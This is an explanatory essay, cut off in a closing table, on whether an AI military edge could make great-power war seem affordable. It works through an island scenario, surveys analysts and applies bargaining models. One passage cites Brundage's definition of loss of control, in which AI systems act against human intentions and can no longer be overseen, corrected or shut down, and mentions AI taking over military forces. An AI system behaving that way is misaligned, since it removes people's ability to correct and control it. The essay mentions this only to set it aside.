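# How military AI advantage could make war seem affordable and raise the risk of escalation between great powers

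## The argument, step by step

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does wartime work that armed forces once needed trained people to do. It sorts satellite images and intercepted messages, plans supply routes and strikes, steers drones, probes an enemy's computer networks and helps factories make weapons. A state has an AI advantage when it leads a rival in one or more of these uses. The United States and China are competing for that lead, and both have nuclear weapons.

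Analysts disagree about whether an AI advantage would make war more or less likely. It might keep the peace, since a weaker rival has good reason to give way before fighting starts. Others expect it to raise the risk, because the leading state may come to see the likely losses from war as acceptable, even against another great power. Their argument has five premises.

1. AI gives one state a large military edge over its rival.
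2. The leaders of that state believe in the edge.
3. They conclude that war would cost them little.
4. That belief makes them readier to fight, or to press demands that they would otherwise have kept to themselves.
5. The rival is a great power, so the conflict can escalate, in the worst case to nuclear war.

The argument does not need premise 1, because a mistaken belief in an advantage affects a cabinet's decisions in the same way as a correct one. The other four premises form a chain. If each has a 70 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is about 24 per cent, so a reader can find every step plausible and still think the outcome unlikely. The 70 per cent figure is an illustration, not a forecast.

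### Two states and an island

In a hypothetical case, State A leads in military AI, and its rival, State B, has nuclear weapons. Both claim an island, which B governs. Ten years ago, A's generals advised against taking it by force because a landing would have taken many months and killed thousands of people, which the public would not have accepted. Since then, A has bought software that finds B's ships in sensor data within minutes, and fleets of uncrewed boats and aircraft that can go in ahead of the troops. The generals now forecast a nine-day campaign with a few hundred dead. A's cabinet sends B an ultimatum, which B refuses because its military staff expects to hold the island. A attacks. B loses ships and strikes the ports from which A's fleet sailed, and both governments put their nuclear forces on alert.

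The cost of war here means everything that A expects to lose by fighting: lives, money, territory, support at home and whatever B's retaliation destroys. A's leaders weigh it against the value of what is in dispute, so they may accept a few hundred deaths in a war over a province but not in one over an empty rock. Escalation is a rise in the intensity, geographical scope or stakes of a conflict, up to nuclear use. B's strike on the ports is already an escalation because it extends the war from the island to A's mainland.

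A and B also hold beliefs that cannot both be right. If A's staff puts A's chance of winning at 80 per cent and B's staff puts B's at 50, the total is 130 per cent. Political scientists call this mutual optimism. There are normally peaceful settlements that both sides would prefer to war, such as a lease or joint administration of the island. This bargaining range shrinks as either side grows more confident or expects to lose less by fighting.

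Whether A's AI advantage helps it take the island depends on how it affects what strategists call the offence-defence balance, which is how hard it is to take territory or destroy forces compared with protecting them. Software that finds ships helps whichever side is hunting them, and if B has a decent version, A's landing fleet may be the easier target. An AI advantage that mainly helped defenders would make A safer but would not help it take the island.

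Premises 3 and 5 are in tension. B presumably has a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. If B can destroy A's cities whatever A does, it is hard to see why A's leaders would expect to lose little in a war with B. They might believe that AI would make a disarming first strike possible, by letting them find and destroy B's nuclear forces before B could use them. They might expect the fighting to stay around the island because they think B would not risk its own destruction for it. Or they might expect B to yield to the ultimatum without a war.

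To disarm B, A would need something close to what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers. The political scientist James Fearon rejects that possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. In his view, even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that matches skilled people at most cognitive tasks, would provide neither a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against one. He adds that a nuclear state can respond to coercion by raising the risk of nuclear war if the issue matters enough to it. A's leaders may accept all of this and still bet that B does not care enough about the island to take that risk.

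### Who makes the argument

Michael O'Hanlon, a defence analyst at the Brookings Institution, argues from history in *Artificial intelligence, international security, and the risk of war* that wars often occur when an aggressor has developed a theory of rapid and fairly easy victory. The theory often rests on a new technology that the aggressor believes it has built into its forces and war plans sooner than its adversary. O'Hanlon thinks AI is especially likely to create this danger because it can speed up both the pace of war and attacks on command-and-control systems, the networks through which leaders direct their forces. An attacker might therefore think it could remove the enemy's leadership in the first hours.

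O'Hanlon's evidence is a series of wars from 1914 to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. He grants that some aggressors never expected a quick success and that quick victories do sometimes happen. But he counts only wars that broke out, not states that held a technological lead and stayed at peace, so his list cannot show how often such a lead ends in an attack. He concludes only that a partial advantage in AI, "whoever may believe they attain it", will not make a future war easy or a quick victory predictable. He is warning leaders against premise 3, which he thinks they are liable to believe.

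In O'Hanlon's argument, war looks less daunting because it would be short. It can also look less daunting because machines would be lost instead of soldiers, which is the starting point for Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. Machine learning already allows armed forces to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons in many battlefield roles. This reduces casualties at the outset of an offensive war, which makes the war politically easier to start. Between states of similar strength, they foresee more low-intensity conflicts, any of which might grow into a wider war. They point out that their worry requires fewer assumptions about future technology than worries about superintelligent AGI. The example of states A and B also assumes only that A has better drones and software than B.

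The theory of war gives a reason to expect governments to fight more readily when war does them less harm. As Gartzke notes in *Blood and Robots*, adversaries settle most disagreements by talking, and they sometimes fight because they disagree about who would win. Theories of why wars are not more frequent assume that war does serious harm to lives and livelihoods. If machines let a state wage war with little such harm, that assumption becomes weaker, and Gartzke expects governments to change how they use force. His reasoning suggests the direction of the change but not its size. His argument is also about governments, and voters may respond differently. *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2023), a RAND doctoral dissertation, found that robotic technology made no significant difference to Russian public support for an intervention in a hypothetical scenario.

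*Ghost in the Machine* (2025), an essay in the Texas National Security Review, argues that Western nations have put too much faith in unmanned systems, and that human passions will probably make machine wars easier to start, harder to finish and just as messy for soldiers and civilians. If so, premise 4 holds but the belief in premise 3 is false. That is worse for everyone than if both were true, because A lands on the island expecting a nine-day war and ends up in one that lasts years.

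The belief in premise 2 may be spreading faster than the knowledge that would justify it. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, observe that more policymakers and analysts now expect AI to transform war, though the study of how it will do so is still at an early stage. In a summary published as Homeland Security Newswire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, they warn American planners against hoping for an "unassailable AI first-mover advantage". An AI advantage is also hard to see from outside. Sarah Kreps, in her own chapter of Kreps and colleagues, notes that a rival can count nuclear missiles, whereas progress in AI is contained in datasets, proprietary code and private computing clusters. A's cabinet can therefore overrate its lead for a long time before anything corrects the mistake.

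*Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* examines this argument most directly. Four RAND researchers, Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak, published the article on 15 July 2025 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine on nuclear and other global dangers. They include low-cost war among six pathways from AI to a major conflict, but conclude that AI probably won't cause one.

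Mueller gave his own reasons for doubt two months later, in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues. He argues that two things must happen for competition over AI to cause wars that would not otherwise occur. First, AI must give leaders a motive. The possible motives he lists include hubris and "perceived invincibility", which are close to premises 2 and 3. Deterrence must then fail, meaning that these leaders weigh the likely consequences and still decide that force is a good idea. Mueller expects major wars between great powers to remain the easiest to deter, because the losses would clearly be heavy and leaders are reluctant to take large risks knowingly.

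A defender of the argument would object to the word "knowingly", because State A's leaders do not think they are taking a large risk. Mueller's own chapter partly supports this objection. He holds that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do, and he attributes major wars in large part to clever leaders who had fairly good information and decided badly. He also thinks limited attacks are harder to prevent than large ones, since they look safer and less expensive, and that a small war can turn into a big one. A nine-day campaign for an island is a limited attack of this kind. His doubts therefore apply most to a deliberate, all-out war and less to a small war that A's leaders expect to keep small. He recommends that a leading country with a nervous rival avoid overselling the military potential of AGI, though he concedes that companies seeking investment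 have every reason to oversell it.

### Preventive war and pre-emptive attack

State A attacks because war looks cheap. States also attack because waiting looks dangerous, and strategists distinguish two forms of that fear.

| | Preventive war | Pre-emptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Why the attacker strikes | It expects to be weaker later | It believes that the other side is about to strike |
| When it expects the blow | In months or years, if ever | Within hours or days |
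| In the island case | B bombs A's drone factories before A's lead grows | B sees A's fleet leave port and fires first |

The Royal Australian Air Force distinguishes pre-emptive from preventive strikes by the evidence for the threat. A pre-emptive strike answers a clearly imminent danger, while a preventive strike keeps an adversary from acquiring the means to attack. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues that a pre-emptive war may be lawful, but a merely preventive one usually is not. Even specialists use the terms differently. In the same volume, Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, uses "preemptive war" for an attack meant to stop a rival from obtaining some intolerable AI capability, which is a preventive war by the definitions above.

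A's confidence and B's fear can reinforce each other. Suppose A offers to leave the island alone for good. B cannot hold A to that promise once A is stronger, so B may prefer to fight this year. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. If B also thinks that its forces would not survive A's first strike, it has a reason to fire early in any confrontation. A's AI advantage can therefore lower crisis stability, the degree to which neither side gains by striking first, even if A's leaders have no wish to fight. A can have a preventive motive too. Mueller mentions that a state with AGI might attack to keep its lead.

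### Three other arguments about AI and war

Leaders choose a low-cost war because they expect to gain from it. Several better-known fears about AI involve no such choice. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, separates changes in how states perceive the balance of power from two other dangers: planners who rely on brittle AI advice, and autonomous weapons that act too fast for governments to signal their intentions. The advice would come from decision-support systems, software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for the people who make the decision. Such a system could give A's cabinet its nine-day forecast, so bad advice can be a cause of premise 3. CSIS also notes that researchers have explored these claims only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, a limit that also applies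 to the low-cost argument.

War by accident or at machine speed does not require anyone to think that war is cheap. Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock-market "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated systems on both sides react to one another and cause great damage before any human can understand events and stop them. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) fear that AI will flood leaders with information in a crisis, worsen their blind spots and speed up escalation. Those leaders misjudge under pressure, whereas A's cabinet misjudges despite having months to think. Mueller doubts that wars start by accident, and calls the historical evidence for his view strong.

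The remedies differ as well. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement. States would share information about military systems that use machine learning, so that an accident is less likely to escalate. Such an agreement could help once A and B were already shooting, but it would not stop a landing that A's cabinet had ordered.

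Another fear is that governments will let machines launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* reports that this fear has spread from universities to the United Nations, the US Congress and US-China summits. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. The article argues that AI is unlikely to start a nuclear war any time soon and that people are the greater worry. The island case gives some support to this view, because humans on both sides control the nuclear weapons throughout and the Biden-Xi agreement would not have prevented any of what happens.

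The most radical of these fears is loss of control, which Brundage defines as advanced AI systems beginning to act against human intentions when people can no longer oversee, correct or shut them down. Mueller sets aside the version in which AI takes over military forces and starts wars, because it is unlikely in the near term and avoidable. The argument that AI could make war seem affordable does not depend on whether Mueller is right. Even if A's software does exactly what A's officers order, the better it performs in exercises, the more attractive the landing looks to the cabinet.

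## How large a military edge AI could give, and how long it would last

State A's forecast of a nine-day campaign assumes that better software will make its forces much better. Whether it does depends on which parts of fighting AI improves and whether B gets the same improvement. In a January 2026 RAND report, Zachary Burdette and six colleagues divide warfare into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. For each, they ask which approach AI favours. The answers don't settle which country AI favours, because if cheap drones beat expensive jets, for example, A benefits only if it can build the drones.

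### Quantity against quality

For decades the United States has bought small numbers of highly capable, expensive aircraft, expecting better technology to make up for a rival's numbers. Burdette and colleagues think AI will make numbers matter more. Once software can fly an aircraft, the buyer no longer pays for a cockpit, an ejection seat or years of pilot training, and can afford to lose the machine. According to ScienceBlog's *Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, an article about their report, one crewed Chinese J-20 fighter costs as much as 4.7 robotic fighters similar to the experimental American XQ-58 Valkyrie.

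The report supports this with the Lanchester square law, a model of attrition from the time of the First World War. It assumes that every aircraft on each side can fire at the enemy and destroys enemy aircraft at a constant rate. A side's fighting strength is then L × N², where N is its number of aircraft and L is the lethality of each one. The number is squared because a larger force fires more shots and spreads the enemy's shots over more targets. *Drones and the Changing Character of War* draws the same contrast for soldiers, whose combat power rises with the square of their number but only in proportion to their lethality.

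In ScienceBlog's example, 300 superb jets meet 950 simpler drones. Each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone, about the advantage Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, had over the American P-51D in 1945. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win. About 304 drones survive, so their side loses about 646 aircraft to destroy 300. At the J-20's price ratio, the 950 drones would cost no more than 202 of the jets. Burdette and colleagues suspect that a nine-to-one advantage in lethality is about the best any side can get against a sophisticated rival.

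The result depends heavily on price. With equal budgets, the side with the cheaper aircraft wins if the square of the price ratio exceeds the lethality ratio. At a price ratio of 4.7 it wins easily, since 4.7² is about 22. If each jet cost less than three times as much as a drone, the jets would win again. Robotic aircraft may not stay so cheap. An article in War on the Rocks notes that most of the cost of building a fighter comes from things other than accommodating a pilot. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* notes that computer-aided design and smaller components should have held fighter costs down, yet costs grew. The US Air Force now plans to field thousands of uncrewed Collaborative Combat Aircraft at a lower price, but its record does not assure success.

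Geography also limits the advantage of numbers. A drone that cannot reach the island adds nothing to N, and *Drones and the Changing Character of War* notes that massing forces stops helping once extra units no longer fit in the space. Burdette and colleagues themselves expect expensive systems to keep important roles.

If they are right about the general direction, the winner will be the country that can build adequate machines in large numbers and replace them quickly, and its software need only be good enough. That would weaken the link between leading in AI and leading in war. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official at the Center for a New American Security, draws a similar conclusion for the United States in *خسارة حرب المستقبل* (2026). Stealth and precision-guided weapons once put the country far ahead of its rivals, but he argues that drones and AI will not, because affordable versions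 are spreading to small states and even armed groups.

### Hiding against finding

Modern forces try to find targets by combining satellite images, radar returns and intercepted signals. AI can do this far faster than human analysts, and cheap sensors give it more data. If detection improved without limit, ships and missile launchers could not hide, and the side with better software could destroy the other's forces at its own pace.

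Burdette and colleagues expect forces that are hiding to keep up with those searching for them, provided that they invest in deception. They describe software that would move swarms of decoys, generate false radio traffic, time troop movements for the gaps between satellite passes, and reveal a few real units where they would confuse the enemy most. This would give the enemy too many plausible targets. If one launcher stands among nineteen identical-looking decoys, an attacker who wants to be sure of destroying it needs at least twenty missiles.

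Fusing data from many sensors into one picture is an NP-hard problem, which means nobody knows a method that solves every case quickly as the number of objects grows, so more computing power doesn't guarantee an answer in time. But NP-hardness describes the worst cases, and approximate methods often do well on ordinary ones, so a side trying to hide has to create the difficult cases deliberately. A simpler limit is that AI can't analyse information its sensors never collected.

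Geist and Blumenthal had already argued in *Military Deception* (2019) that technologies of misdirection were winning. Edward Geist also co-wrote the 2026 report with six others, so the two works are not independent support for the claim. Neither work can settle how well deception would work against the best current systems, because armed forces keep their sensors and decoys secret.

In a fight over the island, the result would depend on which side has to move. B can scatter its launchers in forests and garages and surround them with dummies. A can use decoy ships, but its landing force must eventually cross open water to a beach.

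### Centralised against decentralised command

A general can't pay attention to every unit at once, but software that reads all reports together might let a single headquarters run the battle. It might equally let each drone swarm fight on its own. Burdette and colleagues expect neither extreme to win and think armed forces will still want mission command, in which leaders set the goal and local units work out how to achieve it. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) describes the leaders' part as stating their intent, deciding how much risk they will tolerate and defining the outcome they want. Some German units practised mission command in both world wars, and NATO has made it its philosophy of command.

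Their reason is that armies lack information more than brainpower. A platoon knows what is happening in the wood in front of it, while headquarters knows where the enemy's reserves are. Better software makes both more capable, but each still knows things the other doesn't, especially when jamming cuts the link between them.

*Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management* gives the example of a soldier named Shevchenko, whose software interprets intermittent heat signatures as a possible artillery position. Shevchenko requests a strike through a combat system called DELTA while analysts at headquarters are still analyzing the whole battlefield. AI speeds up this decision because the army had already authorized someone at the front to make it.

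The gain should therefore go to armed forces that trust junior leaders and train them well. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen finds that smaller staffs equipped with AI produce better options more quickly than large traditional ones. He adds that they need officers who understand AI and can take control if the network fails, and such officers take years to train. *Meaningful Human Command* raises the further difficulty that some principles of mission command may not apply to machines. A lieutenant who knows the reason for an order to destroy a bridge can hold back if that reason disappears, but a drone with the same order may destroy the bridge anyway.

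### Cyber offence against cyber defence

Defenders are at a disadvantage because they have to protect millions of lines of code, while an intruder needs only one usable flaw. Burdette and colleagues expect AI to reduce this disadvantage in the long term, largely because it could help programmers remove flaws before anyone installs the software. Military networks would then be harder to break into, though never impossible. The AI guarding a network would also become a target, because an intruder who took it over would gain access to the rest of the network.

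In the shorter term attackers may do better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the tools that help programmers find flaws also help intruders exploit them. An armed force with new software benefits from such tools early on, while one that runs radars on thirty-year-old code is in danger until it replaces the code. Al Jazeera's *معركة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. كيف تحافظ أمريكا على مكانتها كقوة عظمى؟* summarises a Washington Post column in which the strategist Hal Brands writes that advanced models already find software flaws faster than humans can.

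Spending also changes the balance between attackers and defenders. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) discusses a 2019 finding by Garfinkel and Dafoe that when both sides invest more, the attacker tends to gain if total investment is low and the defender tends to gain if it is high. Rebecca Slayton argues that there is no single cyber balance, because the balance depends on what it costs an organisation to build and manage its capabilities, and those costs differ between organisations. State A might easily hack State B's ports and railways, for example, but fail to hack its air defences. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) applies Slayton's argument to AI.

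Even a successful intrusion may have little strategic effect. Publicly known cyber operations have mostly fallen short of strategic expectations, according to Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*. He identifies three characteristics that have confined most of them to tactical uses, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. Past operations are therefore a poor guide to what A could do with much better tools. Of RAND's four forecasts, the one about cyber defence is the most vulnerable to surprise, because a new model can change what attackers can do within weeks, while a navy needs years to replace its software.

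### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, expects a much sharper break than Burdette and colleagues, who describe changes within familiar kinds of warfare. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argues that AI systems will soon be able to do AI research themselves. Vast numbers of copies working around the clock could then make a decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less. This would lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, which would in turn speed up research on robots and weapons. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with a technological lead of a few decades destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few of its own soldiers. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

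Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a similar argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). A state whose AI improved itself with little human help might gain enormous power over everyone else, so they expect rivals to sabotage the project before it gets that far. RAND's *Potential for U.S.-China Cooperation on Reducing AI Risks* (2025) also takes seriously the possibility of "wonder weapons" that could overwhelm a country's intelligence systems, information networks and cyber defences.

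If these writers are right, most of the previous four contests matter less. Decoys and cheap drones protect B against an opponent with somewhat better tools, but they would do little against one that could tell the decoys from the real launchers, or switch off B's radars on the morning of the landing. The argument holds even if AI does not favour attackers in general, as long as one side gets far enough ahead and uses its lead before the other catches up.

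### From an idea to a fighting force

Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues, considers both sudden wonder weapons and a broad shift in the balance of power too unlikely to justify an intense arms race or an attack on a rival. One of his reasons is that organizations are slow to put research into use. If an AGI had a brilliant idea for making drone swarms work, people would still have to turn it into factories, production processes and "a thousand tiny policy decisions". The armed forces would then face thousands more choices before units could use the swarm. At each stage, people disagree about costs and benefits and hold information they do not share. He thinks this firmly limits how quickly any group can act together, however clever the AI advising it.

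He also argues that there are limits to what an AGI could foresee. If a general chooses between two routes of attack by tossing a coin in private, no intelligence can predict the choice before the order goes out. Forecasts of a war are also hard to check, because no real test data exist for a battle that has never happened. An AGI might improve the simulations, but it would be very difficult to tell whether they were better or badly misleading. A's nine-day forecast is hard to check for the same reason.

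Defenders of the decisive lead can reply that superintelligence would also design the factories, and that robots could build and staff them. This reply has some force, because the more work machines do between the design and the finished weapon, the fewer human decisions can slow it down. But somebody must build the first robot factories by ordinary means, and an army with human commanders must still persuade them to fight differently. Fearon's obstacles make a sudden advantage less likely, but they don't limit how large a gradual one could become.

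He also does not rule out a large advantage in conventional war. He concludes that AGI will not much increase a state's ability to take large amounts of territory from a nuclear-armed rival, mainly because the rival could destroy some of the invader's cities. Swarms of excellent drones do not remove that danger. His argument therefore applies much more strongly to a nuclear power's homeland than to an outlying island.

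*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) raises a different problem. Commercial AI was developed in conditions that war mostly lacks. Companies such as OpenAI work in peaceful societies, with abundant data, settled rules and customers who report errors. In war, the enemy hides, lies and changes its behaviour, and great powers fight each other so rarely that there is little data on such wars. A program that recognises ships perfectly in peacetime images may fail in war, when crews try to fool it. The problem is most serious for judging an enemy's plans and much less so for supply, maintenance or arms production, where a wartime army resembles a large company.

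Opponents can also attack the AI. RAND's *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (2026) examines attacks that disrupt, deny or manipulate military systems, a danger that grows as commanders rely more on those systems. The Atlantic Council's *How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare* shows that a rival can attack the data, algorithms and computers through hacking, bombing or electromagnetic interference. For example, B could jam the links to A's uncrewed boats or bomb the data centre that plans their routes. The paper concludes that military AI does not produce "shock and awe" by itself, and that NATO's edge will come from integrating it well.

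CSET's *Artificial Intelligence in Competition* adds that winning the AI race does not guarantee a military benefit unless the winner has a theory of victory, a plan for using better AI to get the outcome it wants. A might find all of B's ships and still have no way to make B accept the loss of the island.

### How long a lead lasts

In the column that Al Jazeera reports, Brands writes that American companies still have the best models but that their lead is neither assured nor permanent. Epoch AI, an institute that measures AI progress, reported in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* compared models using scores from a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. The leading American model scored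 9.3 per cent higher than the leading Chinese one in January 2024 and 1.7 per cent higher in February 2025. Such comparisons cover only models that outsiders can test. A laboratory may have a better model that it has not released, so the true gap could be larger or smaller.

Brands says that China copies advanced American models and tries to get around US restrictions on advanced chip exports. But Gupta and Reddie (2026) note in *The LLM Mirage* that Chinese firms trained Hunyuan-Large and DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with those restrictions. In December 2025, the US government allowed sales of more powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers.

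Gupta and Reddie argue mainly that the most advanced models are a poor measure of military power. Ukraine's armed forces use models with a few million parameters, the numbers a model adjusts during training. These models are about a thousandth the size of the smallest large language models and run on a device about fourteen times less powerful than an H200. Another example is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training software to identify radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. Neither project needed a leading model. For many battlefield tasks, having the right data and cheap chips in thousands of drones matters more than having the best model in a data centre.

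The time it takes to field a weapon is another reason a lead in AI models may not produce an equal lead in forces. Suppose that A gets a new model seven months before B and needs five years to turn it into trained units with enough machines. A's units will be ready seven months before B's if B also needs five years, but five months after B's if B needs only four.

A seven-month lead would matter much more if research ran ten times faster than before, as Aschenbrenner forecasts. It would contain almost six years of progress at the old pace, and B could be far behind by the time it copied A's first model. Judging a lead therefore requires knowing how fast the leader is moving as well as how many months ahead it is. Bringing that progress to the battlefield would still take production and training, unless it came as software. A software update can reach a cyber unit or a fleet of existing drones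 in a day, so a sudden advantage is most plausible in those areas.

An advantage in military forces can outlast the advantage in AI models that produced it. If one country has already built an uncrewed fleet and trained its officers to use it, a rival can match its software within months and still need years to build and train an equivalent force. Jackson (2026) makes a related point about national competition in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, arguing that a country that copes well with accidents, misuse and disruption could overtake the early leader.

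## What a fall in the cost of war does to the chance of war

If State A expects to lose little in a war with State B over an island, it seems more likely to attack, but B may also see how strong A has become and give ground before anyone fires. Political scientists work out which effect is larger with a bargaining model that Fearon set out in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In this model, war destroys lives and property, so both sides would do better to agree in advance on whatever division the fighting would produce. An explanation of a war therefore has to show why the two governments missed such a deal, not just why one of them thought fighting was worthwhile.

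### The range of possible settlements

Let the stake be worth 1. If A and B fight, the winner takes all of it, and A wins with probability p and B with probability 1 − p. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB, both as fractions of the stake, so fighting is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B.

A prefers any peaceful share above p − cA to war, and B prefers any settlement that gives A less than p + cB to war. Both therefore prefer any split between those two points to fighting. This bargaining range has a width of cA + cB, the total cost of the war. In Fearon's example, two players have to divide $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, so both gain from any split that gives each more than $30.

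Because cA is a fraction of the stake, it falls if A expects to lose less or comes to want the island more.

Fearon's argument requires three assumptions. First, both governments know that there is a single true probability of victory, even if their estimates of it differ. Second, neither likes gambling for its own sake, so each considers a guaranteed half of the stake at least as good as an even chance of everything or nothing. Third, the two sides can divide the stake finely or use payments to make up for an uneven split.

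### An edge that both sides can see

Suppose that A's chance of winning a war, p, is 0.50 and that war would cost each side 0.10. The bargaining range runs from 0.40 to 0.60. Then A fields much better AI, which raises p to 0.70 and cuts A's cost to 0.02. If B knows about both changes, the range becomes 0.68 to 0.80. This range is narrower and more favourable to A, but B still does better to concede something within it than to fight.

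B starts out holding the whole island. Ten years ago A might have had an even chance of winning at a cost of 0.60. War was then worth −0.10 to A, less than leaving B in possession, so a threat to invade would not have been credible. At a chance of 0.70 and a cost of 0.02, war is worth 0.68 to A and the threat is credible. To keep the peace, B would have to hand over at least 0.68 of the island's value, perhaps through a long lease and a share of its revenue. So even when both sides know everything relevant, A presses demands it would once have kept to itself, as part of premise 4 claims. War does not follow, because B has good reason to concede.

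Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, makes a general objection to explaining wars by military power. Two governments can account for anything they both know before a war, including who is stronger, in a settlement. He compares this to a poker game. If each player always held the same hand and everyone knew it, the players with bad hands would stop betting. Early and Gartzke (2021), in *Spying from Space*, add that new technology changes what nations can do to one another, but that this usually affects diplomatic bargains rather than fighting.

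The objection is strong against any simple claim that a large military lead results in war, but it depends on both sides seeing the lead the same way.

### When the two sides disagree about the odds

Now suppose A's staff puts A's chance of winning at 70 per cent, while B's staff puts it at 55 per cent. B then gives itself a 45 per cent chance, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to 115 per cent, which is a case of mutual optimism.

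With costs of 0.10 each, A will accept no less than 0.70 − 0.10, or 0.60, and B will concede up to 0.55 + 0.10, or 0.65, so they can settle anywhere between 0.60 and 0.65. If A comes to expect fewer losses and its cost falls to 0.02, it will accept no less than 0.68. B will still concede no more than 0.65, so no settlement is possible, even though neither side has changed its estimate of the odds.

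The two sides can find a settlement only if the gap between their estimates is smaller than cA + cB. In this example the gap is 0.15, so a fall in the total cost from 0.20 to 0.12 rules out a settlement. When two governments both fear heavy losses, they can misjudge each other badly and still agree on terms.

Fearon points out, though, that two fully rational observers with the same information should reach the same estimate, so governments will keep disagreeing only if at least one of them has secrets or reasons badly. If secrets were the only obstacle to agreement, both sides could gain by sharing them.

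He uses the Russo-Japanese War of 1904 to show why states don't just tell each other how strong they are. Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had an even chance of winning if they attacked at once. He had better grounds for his view, because Japanese intelligence had studied Russian weaknesses in the region and Japan's generals knew how far their largely untested army had improved. Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia felt strong and made no real concessions. Japan could not solve this by explaining its strength, because the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and describing the plan of attack would have made the attack less likely to work.

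AI makes this difficulty worse. A missile test shows an enemy that a missile works without showing how to stop it. But if A demonstrated the software that finds B's ships, B could immediately start designing decoys. *AI takeoff and nuclear war*, an essay on how very rapid AI progress would affect the risk of war, argues that a state may believe it has a technological advantage but be unable to use it on a small scale without letting its rival learn and respond. The essay also predicts that faster technological change will increase the amount and value of private information.

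Political scientists disagree about whether mutual optimism can explain wars between rational states. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay argued in 2007 that it can't. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, reply that in Fey and Ramsay's models, one side can impose peace on an opponent that strictly prefers war, which no real state can do. The reply is convincing on that point, since a state can't prevent an attack just by preferring to negotiate.

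Slantchev and Tarar's own model can be applied to the island. B makes A one offer without knowing whether A's AI really works. If it does, A wins with probability 0.70, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.55. B can make a generous offer that A would accept in either case, or a mean one that A would accept only if its AI were a disappointment. B gains from the mean offer when it puts the chance that the AI works below

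(0.70 − 0.55) / (0.70 − 0.55 + cA + cB).

With costs of 0.10 each, the threshold is about 43 per cent. If A's cost falls to 0.02, the threshold rises to about 56 per cent. If B thinks the AI is equally likely to work or fail, it makes the generous offer in the first case and there is no war. In the second case it makes the mean offer, and there is war if the AI works. B takes this risk because A, now able to fight at little cost, must be offered more to keep the peace, which makes B more willing to gamble that A is bluffing.

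Fearon himself suggests that limits on human reasoning may cause more disagreements about who would win a war than military secrets do. If secrets were often the cause, leaders should lower their estimate of victory when an opponent refuses to back down, and diplomatic records should show them doing so. He knew of no clear case of this. Leaders often revise their view of how determined an enemy is, but apparently not of how strong it is. A's cabinet may likewise go on trusting its nine-day forecast after B rejects the ultimatum, even though B's confidence should worry it.

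### A final demand to an opponent of unknown resolve

War can also break out when both sides agree on the odds. Suppose they agree that A's chance of winning is p, but A doesn't know how much B is prepared to lose. A makes one final demand, and B either accepts it or fights. Fearon proves that, in a wide class of cases, A's best demand carries some risk of war if A's own cost of fighting is small enough.

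A demands p + d, where p is its chance of winning and d is the amount it asks for beyond that. B keeps 1 − p − d if it accepts and can expect 1 − p − cB if it fights, where cB is B's cost of war. B therefore fights whenever cB is less than d. A knows only that cB lies between k and k + w, with every value equally likely. When d is in that range, the chance of war is (d − k) / w.

A's expected result is what it gets if B accepts, less what it loses if B fights:

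p + d − (d + cA) × (d − k) / w.

A higher d brings A more when B accepts but makes acceptance less likely. Differentiating with respect to d and setting the result to zero gives the best demand, d = (w + k − cA) / 2. Putting this back into the chance of war gives

chance of war = (w − k − cA) / 2w.

The formula holds as long as w is larger than k + cA. Otherwise, A does best by making a demand that even the most determined B would accept, and the risk of war is zero.

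With p at 0.70 and w at 0.20, the results are:

| A's cost | B's cost lies between | A demands | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0 and 0.20 | 0.75 | 25% |
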